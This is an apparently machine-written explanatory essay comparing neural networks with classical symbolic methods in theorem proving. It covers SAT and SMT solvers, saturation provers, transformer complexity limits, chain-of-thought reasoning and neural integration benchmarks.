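# Neural networks and classical symbolic methods in mathematics and theorem proving: where each wins and why

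## The classical methods, the learned models and how they are combined

Automated reasoning is the branch of computer science that builds programs to prove theorems, solve equations and decide whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. Its classical tools are symbolic methods, which manipulate formulas by exact, explicitly written rules. They go back to the Logic Theorist of 1956, which found proofs for 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, as Averill recounts in *Consult the Scholar* (2026). A neural network instead learns from a set of examples, through a training procedure that adjusts its many numerical weights until its output fits the examples. The most important kind here is the language model, which is trained to predict the next token of text (a word or a piece of one) and is used to write answers, proofs and computer code.

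AI systems now prove famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge released a proof of it in November 2026 that Anthropic's language model Claude had helped to find (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Neural networks can therefore clearly contribute to deep mathematics. The remaining question is which method solves a given kind of problem correctly, how reliably, and at what cost.

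### Formal problems, soundness and completeness

A formal problem is written in a language with a fixed grammar and fixed rules of inference, so a program can check whether each step is legal. It typically consists of axioms, which the solver may assume, and a conjecture to derive from them. Translating an ordinary question into this form takes work. Szeider (2026), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, gives the example of a fair timetable, which almost nobody can state as precise constraints even though everyone can describe it in words.

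A method is sound if every conclusion it reaches follows from the axioms. It is complete if, given unlimited time and memory, it finds a proof of every statement that has one. The two properties are independent, since a program that never answers is sound but proves nothing, while one that answers "theorem" to everything misses no theorem but is unsound. Users of automated provers, the programs that search for formal proofs without human help, care much more about soundness than completeness. The rules of the field's annual competition reflect this. Under the rules in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)* (Sutcliffe, 2026), entrants must be sound but need not be complete "in any sense". The organizers test soundness by giving the provers statements that are not theorems.

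Completeness is also a weaker guarantee than it seems. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can settle every question of this general kind, and the tutorial for the solver cvc5 starts from this result. A complete prover will eventually find a proof if one exists, but this could take longer than the two minutes a user might have. If no proof exists, the prover may run forever.

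### SAT solvers

The simplest formal language has only variables that are true or false. A clause in this language is a statement that at least one of several variables or their negations holds, such as "x1 or x2 or not-x3", and a SAT solver takes a list of clauses and decides whether some assignment of truth values satisfies all of them. Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues (2023), in *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, use this small case:

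- x1 or x2 or x3
- not-x1 or not-x2 or not-x3
- not-x1 or x2
- x2 or x3

Setting x1 and x2 to true and x3 to false satisfies all four. With n variables there are 2ⁿ assignments, so trying them one by one quickly becomes impractical as n grows.

Modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, in which the program guesses, works out the consequences, and derives a new clause from each failure. An example formula from Fichte's lecture *Modern SAT Solving* (2026) includes the clauses "d or e", "not-d or e", "b or not-e" and "not-b or not-e". If the solver guesses that e is false, d must be true to satisfy "d or e". This step is called unit propagation. But "not-d or e" is then false, which is a conflict. An older solver would only undo the guess. A clause-learning solver traces the conflict back to the two clauses responsible and combines them. Since d is either true or false, together they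 imply e. This step uses resolution, a rule that takes one clause containing a fact and another containing its negation and joins what remains of both. The solver keeps the new clause "e" permanently. With e true, "b or not-e" requires b to be true and "not-b or not-e" requires it to be false. No guess remains to undo, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

Clause learning saves no work on a formula of four clauses, but it matters a great deal on a large one, because each learned clause rules out every later assignment that would fail for the same reason. Fichte reproduces a 2011 experiment by Katebi and colleagues in which a solver with all the modern features solved 9,068 instances. It solved 4,231 fewer without clause learning and 2,136 fewer with an older rule for choosing the next variable. Problems in the first SAT competition, in 1991, had at most 215 variables, while Fichte puts today's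 limit at 15 to 20 million.

When a solver answers "satisfiable", it also gives an assignment that a user can easily check. An "unsatisfiable" answer has no such assignment, and Fichte and colleagues note that there was no way to verify it in the early competitions. Solvers that also output a proof of unsatisfiability came later.

### SMT solvers and computer algebra systems

Many problems involve numbers as well as truth values. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver adds procedures for arithmetic, arrays and other data types to a SAT solver. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a beginner's tutorial by Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, is the standard introduction. Suppose an integer x must satisfy both "x = 0" and "0 > 3x or x ≥ 1". The SAT solver treats each of the three comparisons as an opaque true-or-false variable and might first set "x = 0" and "x ≥ 1" to true. The arithmetic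 procedure finds that these contradict each other, so the solver adds a clause ruling out the pair. The SAT solver then tries "0 > 3x" instead, which also contradicts "x = 0", so the SMT solver reports that no such x exists. For many theories such a procedure always terminates with an answer, but for others the solver uses heuristics.

Solvers have improved steadily. In a lecture, Barrett (2026) counted 3,100 benchmark problems about fixed-width binary numbers that nobody could solve in 2010. Solvers can now solve all but 200 of them, over 2,000 in less than a second each.

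A computer algebra system, such as Maple or Mathematica, transforms expressions, whereas the other classical tools search for assignments or proofs. It stores one third as the fraction 1/3 rather than as 0.3333, and it differentiates x·sin x by applying the product rule, which gives sin x + x·cos x. Differentiation is purely mechanical, but its reverse, integration, has no single rule that always applies, so these systems combine general algorithms with large collections of special methods. They usually return an answer without a proof. A simplification that replaces √(x²) by x is correct for positive x and wrong for negative x, and the result alone does not show which assumptions the system made. Some answers are still easy to check. For example, differentiating a proposed integral should give back the original function.

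### A saturation proof, step by step

First-order logic can express "for every x", which SAT solvers cannot do directly. The leading automated provers for first-order logic, such as Vampire and E, search for proofs by contradiction using a method called saturation. The prover adds the negation of the conjecture to the axioms, then keeps deriving consequences from the resulting set of clauses until it reaches a contradiction or has nothing new to derive. If it derives the empty clause, which cannot be true, the conjecture follows from the axioms.

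Suppose the axioms are P(a) and "if P(x) then P(f(x))", and the conjecture is P(f(f(a))). In clause form the problem has three entries:

- P(a)
- not-P(x) or P(f(x))
- not-P(f(f(a)))

The prover sorts its clauses into a passive set, for those waiting to be selected, and an active set, for those already selected. In each round, it selects one passive clause, makes it active, draws every inference that combines it with the active clauses, and adds the results to the passive set (Suda, *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, 2025). In the run below, the prover always selects the oldest passive clause. It also follows a common restriction to reduce the number of inferences. If a clause contains a negated fact, the prover matches only on the negated fact.

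| Round | Selected clause | Active clause it combines with | New clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P(a) | none yet | none |
| 2 | not-P(x) or P(f(x)) | P(a), taking x = a | P(f(a)) |
| 3 | not-P(f(f(a))) | no match | none |
| 4 | P(f(a)) | not-P(x) or P(f(x)), taking x = f(a) | P(f(f(a))) |
| 5 | P(f(f(a))) | not-P(f(f(a))) | the empty clause |

The contradiction in round 5 completes the proof. Every step uses resolution, the same rule that produced the SAT solver's learned clause, but here the prover may also substitute a term for x to make two facts match.

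Clause selection is the choice in the second column, and a bad policy can keep even this small search from finding a proof. If the prover keeps postponing not-P(f(f(a))), it can derive P(f(f(f(a)))), then P(f(f(f(f(a))))), and so on forever. These clauses all follow from the axioms, but none of them helps the proof. Completeness therefore depends on fairness, meaning that the prover never postpones a clause forever. This is one reason provers pick the oldest clause at least some of the time.

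Sometimes the prover runs out of waiting clauses. From the single axiom P(a) and the conjecture P(f(a)), it gets the clauses P(a) and not-P(f(a)), which do not match, so it stops without deriving anything. If the inference rules are complete, this shows that the conjecture does not follow from the axiom. *The Vampire Diary* (Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues, 2025) lists running out of clauses as one of two ways in which Vampire can show that a set of clauses is satisfiable. The other is to construct a finite model.

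On real problems, the prover generates too many clauses. It pairs each selected clause with every active clause, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clauses processed, and 10,000 active clauses make about 50 million pairs. Schulz and Möhrmann, in *Performance of Clause Selection Heuristics for Saturation-Based Theorem Proving*, found the same quadratic growth in the waiting set of the prover E, which reached about 30 million clauses after 300 seconds. Provers slow this growth by deleting redundant clauses. For instance, once P(a) is known, "P(a) or Q(b)" adds nothing. *Coming to Terms with Quantified Reasoning* (2016) treats such deletion as necessary for an efficient prover. Even with deletion, the prover still has to choose among millions of clauses.

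Schulz and Möhrmann tested how much the choice of clause matters by holding E's inference rules fixed and varying only the selection policy. They used 13,774 provable problems from TPTP, the standard public library of test problems for automated provers, with 300 seconds for each. Always taking the oldest clause solved 35.8% of them, and preferring clauses with few symbols solved 38.8%. Taking ten small clauses for every old one solved 53.6%, and an "evolved" mixture of five criteria solved 61.2%. About 80% of all the proofs were found within the first second, so extra time helped surprisingly little. Even on some 2,000 problems that four of the policies all solved, only a small share of the selected clauses ended up in the proof. *ProofWatch* (2018) calls the existing heuristics "still quite bad". A perfect policy would select only clauses from the eventual proof, but Suda points out that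 if we could compute such a policy, there would be no search left to do.

### What a language model does instead

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token from the text so far. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. It keeps no set of clauses, applies no inference rules, and has no step that tests whether a line follows from the previous ones. Given the small problem above, a model will very likely write P(f(a)), then P(f(f(a))), then "contradiction", because its training text contains many chains of that form. The same operation could also produce a line with an f too many; as Szeider puts it, "Fluent does not mean correct". A model can then write a check of its own proof, which often helps, but it generates the check by the same process.

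So a language model on its own is neither sound nor complete, but its search is directed. It follows one continuation at a time instead of accumulating 30 million waiting clauses, and it can write down a useful lemma that no small inference step would single out. It also accepts problems in ordinary language, which no symbolic method does.

A proof checker supplies the missing test. It is the part of a proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, that accepts or rejects each step of a finished proof. Averill traces one influential design to a system called LCF. In this design, a small core of the program contains the basic inference rules, and only that core can construct an object of type "theorem". Software built on top of the core, including a language model, can propose anything without endangering soundness. Checking is also far easier than proving, since the checker only has to follow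 the steps it receives.

An accepted proof still guarantees only the statement as someone formalized it. For this reason, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) works through four criteria: the formal statement must mean what mathematicians mean by it, the files must compile, the final theorem must be exactly that statement, and the underlying proof must pass the checker, preferably several checkers written by different people. Software can establish the last three, but experts in both Lean and the mathematics had to read the definition to check the first.

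Symbolic provers benefit from checkers too. Vampire is a large C++ program that passes some of its work to a SAT solver, and a bug in either could produce a false "theorem". *Lean on Vampire Proofs* (2026) addresses this by rebuilding Vampire's proofs, including the steps from its SAT solver, as proofs that Lean can check.

### Four arrangements

Neural networks and symbolic programs can divide the work in several ways, and comparing them means something different in each. Nearly all the evidence concerns four of these arrangements.

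With a *model alone*, the network writes the whole answer and no program checks it before the user sees it. This is the only arrangement that directly compares a network with a symbolic method on the same problem. The network's errors here are also the worst kind, because a wrong answer looks just like a right one.

In a *model with a checker*, the model writes a formal proof, and the checker either accepts it or returns error messages for another attempt. Like an automated prover, this system relies on formal rules to guarantee the result. They differ in how they search, since the network proposes long stretches of proof while the automated prover enumerates small inferences. A weak model spends more computation on failed attempts, but the checker prevents it from producing false theorems.

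When a *model calls a solver*, the network states the problem and reads the result, and the symbolic program does the derivation. In one of Szeider's examples, a user asks for the shortest tour of Austria's nine provincial capitals. The model writes the distances and conditions in a constraint language, and a solver returns a route of 1,564 km and guarantees that no route is shorter. The guarantee covers only the problem as the model wrote it, so if the model leaves out a condition, the solver will return an exact answer to the wrong question. Szeider's results suggest that this translation improves a lot with feedback. On 101 constraint problems in ordinary language, the best fixed workflow got about 70% right, while a version in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could run its code, see the errors and revise got all of them right, at roughly 52 seconds per problem. Neural and symbolic methods mostly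 don't compete in this arrangement, so a fair comparison would set the model's formalization against a human expert's.

In a *solver guided by a network*, the symbolic program runs the search and uses the network only to help make choices. In a SAT solver, these can include which variable to try next and which value to give it, and *G-RRM* (2026) pairs symbolic solvers with a recurrent network along these lines. In a saturation prover, the choice is which clause to select. *Teaching Vampire New Tricks* (Chvalovský, Suda and Urban, 2026) replaces the hand-made ranking of clauses with scores from a network of about 250,000 weights, far fewer than a language model has. Bad choices waste time but cannot make the proof wrong, because every inference still follows the prover's rules. The comparison is between a learned heuristic and a hand-written one inside the same symbolic program, so better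 results with the network are not evidence against symbolic search.

The safety of guidance depends on what the network is allowed to change. Szeider also describes language models that propose extra constraints to shrink a solver's search space. These constraints may exclude valid solutions, so a solver has to work on the original problem in parallel.

Systems often combine these arrangements. A model writing a Lean or Isabelle proof may pass a small goal to a hammer, a tool that sends the goal to automated provers and turns their result into a checked proof. That system is both a model with a checker and a model calling a solver. If one of the provers uses learned clause selection, the system also contains a guided solver.

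## What theory proves about networks and about symbolic search

Some limits on both methods have been proved mathematically, so no amount of training or solver tuning can remove them. The main results for networks concern how much step-by-step work a model can do before it answers, while those for symbolic search concern how long an exact derivation has to be. Nearly all of these results describe the worst case as problems grow without bound, which limits how much they imply about the problems people actually pose.

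### What one pass through a transformer can compute

Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information to each position in the text from other positions, and the layer then processes it. This happens at all positions in parallel. The number of layers is the same for ten tokens as for ten thousand, so a longer input adds parallel computation without adding depth.

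Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, models such a computation as a Boolean circuit, a set of logic gates wired together without loops. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve when their size grows at most polynomially with the input length n. The gates may be AND, OR, NOT or majority (which outputs 1 when more than half its inputs are 1), and each can have any number of inputs.

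William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer of fixed depth, answering in one pass, computes only functions in TC⁰. They assume that the number of bits it uses to store each value is proportional to log n, where n is the input length. Attention takes weighted averages over up to n positions, and constant-depth circuits with majority gates can multiply and divide such values and add n of them together. Each layer can therefore be simulated by a constant-depth circuit, and stacking a fixed number of these circuits keeps the depth constant. Greater precision doesn't seem to remove this limit, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond practical use.

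TC⁰ is a broad class that includes multiplying and dividing long integers, sorting a list, and deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones. It appears to exclude problems that require long chains of steps, each depending on the result of the one before. Merrill and Sabharwal regard this limit as a tradeoff for parallelism. Transformers can train at enormous scale because so much of their work happens at once, and any other architecture built for that scale will probably have a similar limit.

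### Nested formulas and an unproved assumption

*Compressed Subsequence Checking is PSPACE-complete* (2026) uses the formula ((1 and 0) or ((0 and 1) or 1)) as an example. Both (1 and 0) and (0 and 1) give 0, so ((0 and 1) or 1) gives 1, and so does the whole formula. The outer "or" has no value until the brackets inside it do, and a longer formula can be nested nearly as deeply as it is long.

A TC⁰ circuit can rewrite any formula of n symbols into an equivalent one whose depth is proportional to log n, so deep nesting alone is not quite the obstacle. A second circuit can then evaluate the rewritten formula level by level. This puts formula evaluation in NC¹, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with depth proportional to log n and at most two inputs per gate. NC¹ contains TC⁰. Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that formula evaluation is complete for NC¹, meaning that every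 problem in the class can be translated into it by a very simple procedure. So if TC⁰ circuits could evaluate every formula, they could solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be equal.

The claim that one pass cannot evaluate arbitrary nested formulas rests on the assumption that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* described this assumption in January 2026 as widely believed but unproven. A proof might need only a bound similar in form to one already known for parity, the problem of deciding whether the number of 1s in n bits is odd. Any depth-d threshold circuit for parity needs at least about n to the power 1 + 1/cᵈ connections, with c around 2.41. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed in 2019 that bounds of this form for an NC¹-complete problem would prove TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ if they held with c arbitrarily close to 1.

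The question of whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ apparently remained open in 2026, even though AI was proving old conjectures by the dozen. None of the 40 groups of theoretical computer science results in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), as of October 7, has a title announcing a separation of the two classes. The closest result since then is Anthropic's proof in November that VP ≠ VNP, which shows that the permanent, a relative of the determinant, needs more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. The theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the result supplies no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, and TC⁰ and NC¹ are classes of that kind.

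Wide belief that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ is also weaker support than it used to be. The exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how slowly any program must solve satisfiability problems, had a similar standing until OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. If TC⁰ turned out to equal NC¹, the bound on transformers would still hold, but evaluating nested formulas would fall within it. Some harder tasks would remain beyond a single transformer pass under a weaker assumption. Unit propagation, the forced-consequence step in a SAT solver, is complete for P, the class of problems ordinary programs can solve in polynomial time, so one pass cannot do it in general unless TC⁰ equals P.

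The theorem prevents any one fixed model from evaluating every formula of every length in one pass, but it doesn't prevent a large model from doing so for every formula of ordinary size. A balanced formula of a million symbols has a depth of some small multiple of 20, since log₂ of a million is about 20, and large models have many dozens of layers.

### Writing out the steps

A language model can get around the limit by writing intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so T tokens give it T passes in sequence. On the formula above, the model could write "1 and 0 is 0", then "0 and 1 is 0", then "0 or 1 is 1" twice. Each line needs only a lookup and some copying, which one pass can do.

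In 2023, Guhao Feng and colleagues proved that a transformer of constant size can evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve systems of linear equations if it writes out the derivation. Assuming TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a transformer that answers directly would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the problem size. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, by writing t steps. With polynomially many steps, transformers solve exactly the problems in P.

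These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The gain also depends on the length of the chain. A lemma in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a chain whose length grows only like log n adds nothing beyond TC⁰. For n = 1,000 and a two-symbol alphabet, ten tokens allow only 1,024 chains. A shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel, find the valid one, and read off the answer. The same works for any chain of logarithmic length, because the number of possible chains stays polynomial in n.

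In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how many steps a trained network needs. Their task uses the 60 even rearrangements of five objects. The network receives a sequence of n rearrangements and must name the single rearrangement that results from applying them in order. Under the same unproved assumption, no shallow circuit does better than random guessing, which is right one time in 60, once n is large. Small transformers, mostly with four layers, learned to write the running result after each element and then solved every length tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased the running results before the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Networks trained without running results did well on short inputs, but their accuracy collapsed at a length that grew with the number of layers. Of the networks trained to write a fixed number of steps, only those that wrote one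 step per element solved the task.

The same team tested open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on two sets of competition problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Erasing the models' chains of thought lowered their accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Nobody knows what a shallow circuit could achieve on those problems, so the result shows that the models depend on their chains but not that they have to.

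Each step a model writes takes much more computation than a step in a solver. A pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, so a model that uses 100 billion weights performs about 200 billion operations for each token. A SAT solver typically does millions of propagations per second on a single processor core. Writing out steps also doesn't remove the need for search. Satisfiability is probably not in P, and if it isn't, a model that works through a hard formula by trial and error would have the same rapidly growing number of cases to check as the solver, with far more computation per case.

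### Representing parity and learning it

Parity is the clearest example of a function that a network may be able to represent but not learn. A network can compute parity in one pass by counting the ones and testing whether the total is odd. In the learning problem, only some of the n bits affect the label, and the network has to discover which ones from random examples labelled "odd" or "even".

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights w in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Write each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity of the hidden set S becomes the product of its bits, χ_S(x). If p(x) is the network's output and the loss is half the mean squared error, the gradient is

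E[p(x)·∇p(x)] − E[χ_S(x)·∇p(x)],

where E is the average over random inputs and ∇p is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. Only the second term depends on S. There are 2ⁿ possible sets, and their parity functions are uncorrelated with one another. The squared lengths of the second term, added over all 2ⁿ sets, therefore come to exactly E‖∇p‖². For an average set, the squared length is that amount divided by 2ⁿ.

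With 30 bits, this is less than a billionth. An estimate of the gradient from B random examples has a squared error of about E‖∇p‖²/B, so the noise exceeds the signal until B reaches roughly 2ⁿ, or a billion examples. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah published an analysis of this kind in 2017. A larger network doesn't help, because the argument doesn't depend on the network's size.

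Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook way to solve linear equations, is a symbolic method that solves the same problem almost at once. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 if the corresponding bit counts and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose the inputs 110, 011 and 010 have the labels odd, odd and even. Modulo 2, these give the equations s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1 and s₂ = 0, so the first and third bits count. The method needs only slightly more than n examples and about n³ operations. But it breaks down if some labels are wrong, because a single false equation can corrupt the whole solution.

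Intermediate steps help with learning as well as with representation. If the training examples show partial parities along the way, each step depends on just two bits and the gradient points clearly toward the answer. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved in 2024 that a simple transformer trained this way learns parity efficiently, while without those steps it faces the barrier above. Even the parity of all n bits, where there is no hidden subset to find, is difficult for transformers. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin argued in the same year that small changes ruin the weights that compute it on long inputs, and that training tends to find functions that are less sensitive to each bit.

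### How errors add up over a long derivation

Suppose a trained model gets each written step right 99.9% of the time. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by the school method takes 10,000 single-digit products, and one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is 0.999 to the power of the number of steps. For 1,000 steps this is about 37%, and for 10,000 about 0.0045%. To get all 10,000 steps right half the time, the model would need 99.993% accuracy per step. In general, if the number of steps doubles, the error rate per step has to fall by about half to keep the same chance of success.

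People often use this calculation to argue that language models can't do long derivations, but the result depends heavily on errors being independent across steps. Suppose that on 90% of problems the model uses the right method and makes no errors, while on the other 10% it uses a flawed method and gets 1% of the steps wrong. The average error rate is still 0.1% per step, but the model finishes 10,000 steps correctly 90% of the time, about 20,000 times as often as when errors are independent.

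Dependence can also lower the chance of finishing. If the error rate climbs steadily from almost nothing to 0.2% at step 1,000, the chance of finishing 1,000 steps is again about 37%. If it keeps climbing at the same pace, the chance of finishing 10,000 steps is below one in 10⁴⁰. Per-step accuracy on short problems therefore implies very little about long ones, and only tests at several lengths can show which pattern a model follows. The calculation also assumes that any error is fatal, although models sometimes correct their own mistakes.

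Checking each step raises the chance of success far more. Suppose a checker tests each step and the model gets up to three independent attempts at it. A step then fails with probability 0.001³, or one in a billion, and all 10,000 steps succeed 99.999% of the time. This takes about ten extra attempts over the whole derivation. With up to 20 attempts per step, a model that is right only half the time would finish 99% of derivations, averaging about two attempts per step. If the checker examined only the finished result, the 99.9% model would need about 22,000 complete derivations to get one right.

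Retries are not really independent either. If a model gets one step in 5,000 wrong on every attempt, it finishes 10,000 steps only about 14% of the time, however often it tries. The quality of the checker matters just as much. A reviewer that misses one error in ten, as another language model might, lets through one bad step in 10,000, and the chance of a fully correct derivation falls back to 37%. A sound proof checker lets no bad steps through, but it tests only whether each step is legal, so a model can still write thousands of accepted lines that bring it no closer to a proof. The remaining problem is mostly search, much like the one that automated provers face.

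### Where exact search becomes too long

A symbolic prover makes no mistakes apart from bugs, so its limit is the number of steps it must take. In first-order logic, no computable function of a provable statement's length bounds the length of its shortest proof. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, A and "A implies B". If a computable bound existed, a program could check every list up to that length and answer "not provable" if none was a proof of the statement. The program could then decide whether any first-order statement is provable, which Church and Turing proved impossible. First-order provability is therefore only semi-decidable, meaning that a complete prover eventually confirms every provable statement, but no program can recognize all the unprovable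 ones. Some short statements have shortest proofs of immense length. These limits also apply to language models, because they are programs.

Propositional formulas are decidable, but their proofs can still be exponentially long. The classic example is the pigeonhole principle, which says that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. To encode it, each pigeon and hole get a variable that is true if that pigeon is in that hole. The clauses require every pigeon to have a hole and forbid any two from sharing one. Ten holes give 110 variables and 561 clauses, which is tiny by the standards of modern solvers. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof that these clauses are contradictory has a length exponential in n. A basic clause-learning solver derives its clauses by resolution, so it needs exponential time here even if it always chooses the best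 variable and value to try next.

A person can prove the same thing by counting: each of the n + 1 pigeons has at least one hole, so there are at least n + 1 placements, but each of the n holes has at most one pigeon, so there are at most n. Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that resolution also has a short proof if the prover may introduce new variables that abbreviate combinations of old ones.

In a hybrid system, a network that only chooses the next resolution step cannot find a proof shorter than Haken's bound, even if its choices are perfect. A network can avoid the bound by proposing a useful definition or by writing the counting argument in a richer language such as Lean's, though there is no guarantee that a given network will find the right definition.

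The worst-case amount of computation grows even faster in computer algebra. A Gröbner basis is a simplified but equivalent form of a system of polynomial equations, from which a program can eliminate variables one by one. Cylindrical algebraic decomposition also handles inequalities. It divides space into cells on which each constraint is either true throughout or false throughout, then tests one point per cell. It can show, for example, that ax² + bx + c = 0 with a ≠ 0 has a real solution exactly when b² − 4ac ≥ 0. *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026) reports that both methods are doubly exponential in the worst case. If the number of steps grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the number of variables, it is 256 for three variables, 65,536 for four and over four billion for five.

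James Davenport and Joos Heintz showed in 1988 that the answer to the elimination problem that cylindrical decomposition solves can itself be doubly exponentially long. A network that writes answers directly would still have to write all of it, and would also lose exactness. Using a network to choose the order in which to treat the variables is more promising, since any valid order gives a correct result. In one two-variable example in the survey, one order produces 13 cells and the other 89. The first attempt to learn such choices, in 2014, used 7,001 three-variable problems and beat each of the three hand-made rules it chose among. But Shafiq and colleagues point out that one order was best far more often than the others in that data, so a model could do well without learning much about the polynomials.

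### From worst cases to ordinary problems

A worst-case lower bound holds even if only one input at each length is hard. Satisfiability is the standard hard problem of the class NP, yet SAT solvers can solve some industrial formulas with millions of variables. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow calls such a hardness result a starting point for trying other approaches, whereas textbooks once treated it as a reason to give up.

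A major theoretical speedup can also make no difference in practice. The exponential time hypothesis held that 3-SAT, satisfiability with three variables per clause, needs time 2 to the power cn for some fixed c > 0, where n is the number of variables. As Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm reduces the exponent to roughly n·log log n/√(log n), which eventually falls below cn for every c. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reached the same conclusion with a proof that an internal Claude model found. But Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every assignment on inputs below 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that large, so the result does not make practical SAT solvers any faster.

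Proving that a network fails on some inputs doesn't prove that it fails on most. Work by He and colleagues distinguishes tasks that no shallow circuit solves on every input from tasks that none solves on average. A formula that joins many random subformulas with "and" is almost always false, so a model that always answers "false" will score very well on random examples without evaluating the formulas. The rearrangement task has no such shortcut. A network can therefore score highly on a benchmark despite the TC⁰ bound, and a high score doesn't show that it carried out the derivation.

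The theorems are most useful for showing which remedies can work. A fixed transformer can solve the rearrangement task at every length by writing out more steps, but if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no amount of training will let it do so in one pass. Short proofs of the pigeonhole formulas exist in some stronger proof languages but not in resolution, so better guidance can't help a resolution prover find one. How often ordinary mathematics runs into either obstacle is an empirical question, better answered by measurements on longer problems and newer models than by these proofs.

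## Networks trained to write the answers to integrals and equations

*Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (Lample and Charton, 2019) reported a neural network that beat Mathematica, Maple and Matlab at integration. The task seems a poor one for a neural network, since one wrong sign makes the answer false and computer algebra systems already give exact results. The network learned from 80 million pairs of functions and their integrals, with no integration rules programmed in. Critics soon showed that the comparison was much less fair than it looked, mostly because of how the test problems were generated. The same difficulty affects later work on systems of equations.

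### Integration as translation

Lample and Charton treated integration as machine translation, with the function as the source text and its integral as the translation. Their program turns an expression into a tree, with operators at the branching points and numbers and variables at the ends, and writes the tree as a sequence with each operator in front of whatever it acts on. For example, 2 + 3 × (5 + 2) becomes "+ 2 × 3 + 5 2". This notation needs no brackets, and each sequence corresponds to exactly one tree. The program writes an integer as a sign followed by its digits, so 42 takes three tokens.

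The network is a six-layer transformer that reads one such sequence and writes another. As it writes, beam search keeps the most probable partial answers and returns 1, 10 or 50 finished candidates. Lample and Charton checked the candidates with SymPy, a free computer algebra system, by differentiating each one and comparing the result with the original function. They counted a problem as solved if any candidate passed. The network therefore needs the symbolic checker to pick out the right answer when it returns 50 candidates, but not when it returns only one.

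They also trained networks on differential equations, which relate an unknown function to its derivatives. First-order equations involve only the first derivative, and second-order equations also involve the second. The comparison used 500 test problems:

| System | Integrals solved | First-order equations solved | Second-order equations solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematica, 30 seconds per problem | 84.0% | 77.2% | 61.6% |
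| Maple | 67.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Matlab | 65.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Network, one candidate | 98.4% | 81.2% | 40.8% |
| Network, 50 candidates | 99.6% | 97.0% | 81.0% |

The time limit had little effect on Mathematica's score. With three minutes per integral, Mathematica solved 84.6%, and solving every one that timed out would have raised this only to 86.2%. The network usually answered in under a second.

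Some of its answers are impressive. One function it integrated is

(16x³ − 42x² + 2x) / √(−16x⁸ + 112x⁷ − 204x⁶ + 28x⁵ − x⁴ + 1).

The network correctly answered arcsin(4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²), while Mathematica and Matlab found no solution. The polynomial under the root equals 1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)², and Mathematica could solve the integral once the researchers rewrote the polynomial in that form. So the network had picked up a pattern that the symbolic programs did not detect.

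### How the test problems favored the network

A network needs millions of solved examples, but most random functions have no elementary integral, meaning one built from arithmetic, roots, exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions and their inverses. Lample and Charton therefore used three methods to generate examples. These methods produce very different problems, partly because a function can be much shorter than its integral. For example, the integral of x³ sin x is −x³ cos x + 3x² sin x + 6x cos x − 6 sin x.

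The forward generator draws a random function and integrates it with SymPy. It could easily draw x³ sin x, which has only three operators, and SymPy would return the integral, which has 15. The generator discards any function that SymPy fails to integrate, so forward data contain only problems that a symbolic program can already solve.

The backward generator instead picks a random function as the answer, differentiates it, and records the derivative as the problem. To produce the problem x³ sin x, it would have to pick all four terms of the integral with exactly the right coefficients. If it picked −5 sin x instead of −6 sin x, the derivative would be x³ sin x + cos x. With around 10³⁴ possible expressions, it will practically never pick the right one. A more typical pick is something like sin(sin(sin(sin x))), which has five symbols and whose derivative, a product of four cosines, has 17.

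The third generator uses integration by parts, the rule that ∫Fg = FG − ∫fG, where f and g are the derivatives of F and G. With F = x³ and G = −cos x, the generator can add x³ sin x to the data if the data already contain the integral of −3x² cos x. This method produces short problems without using SymPy.

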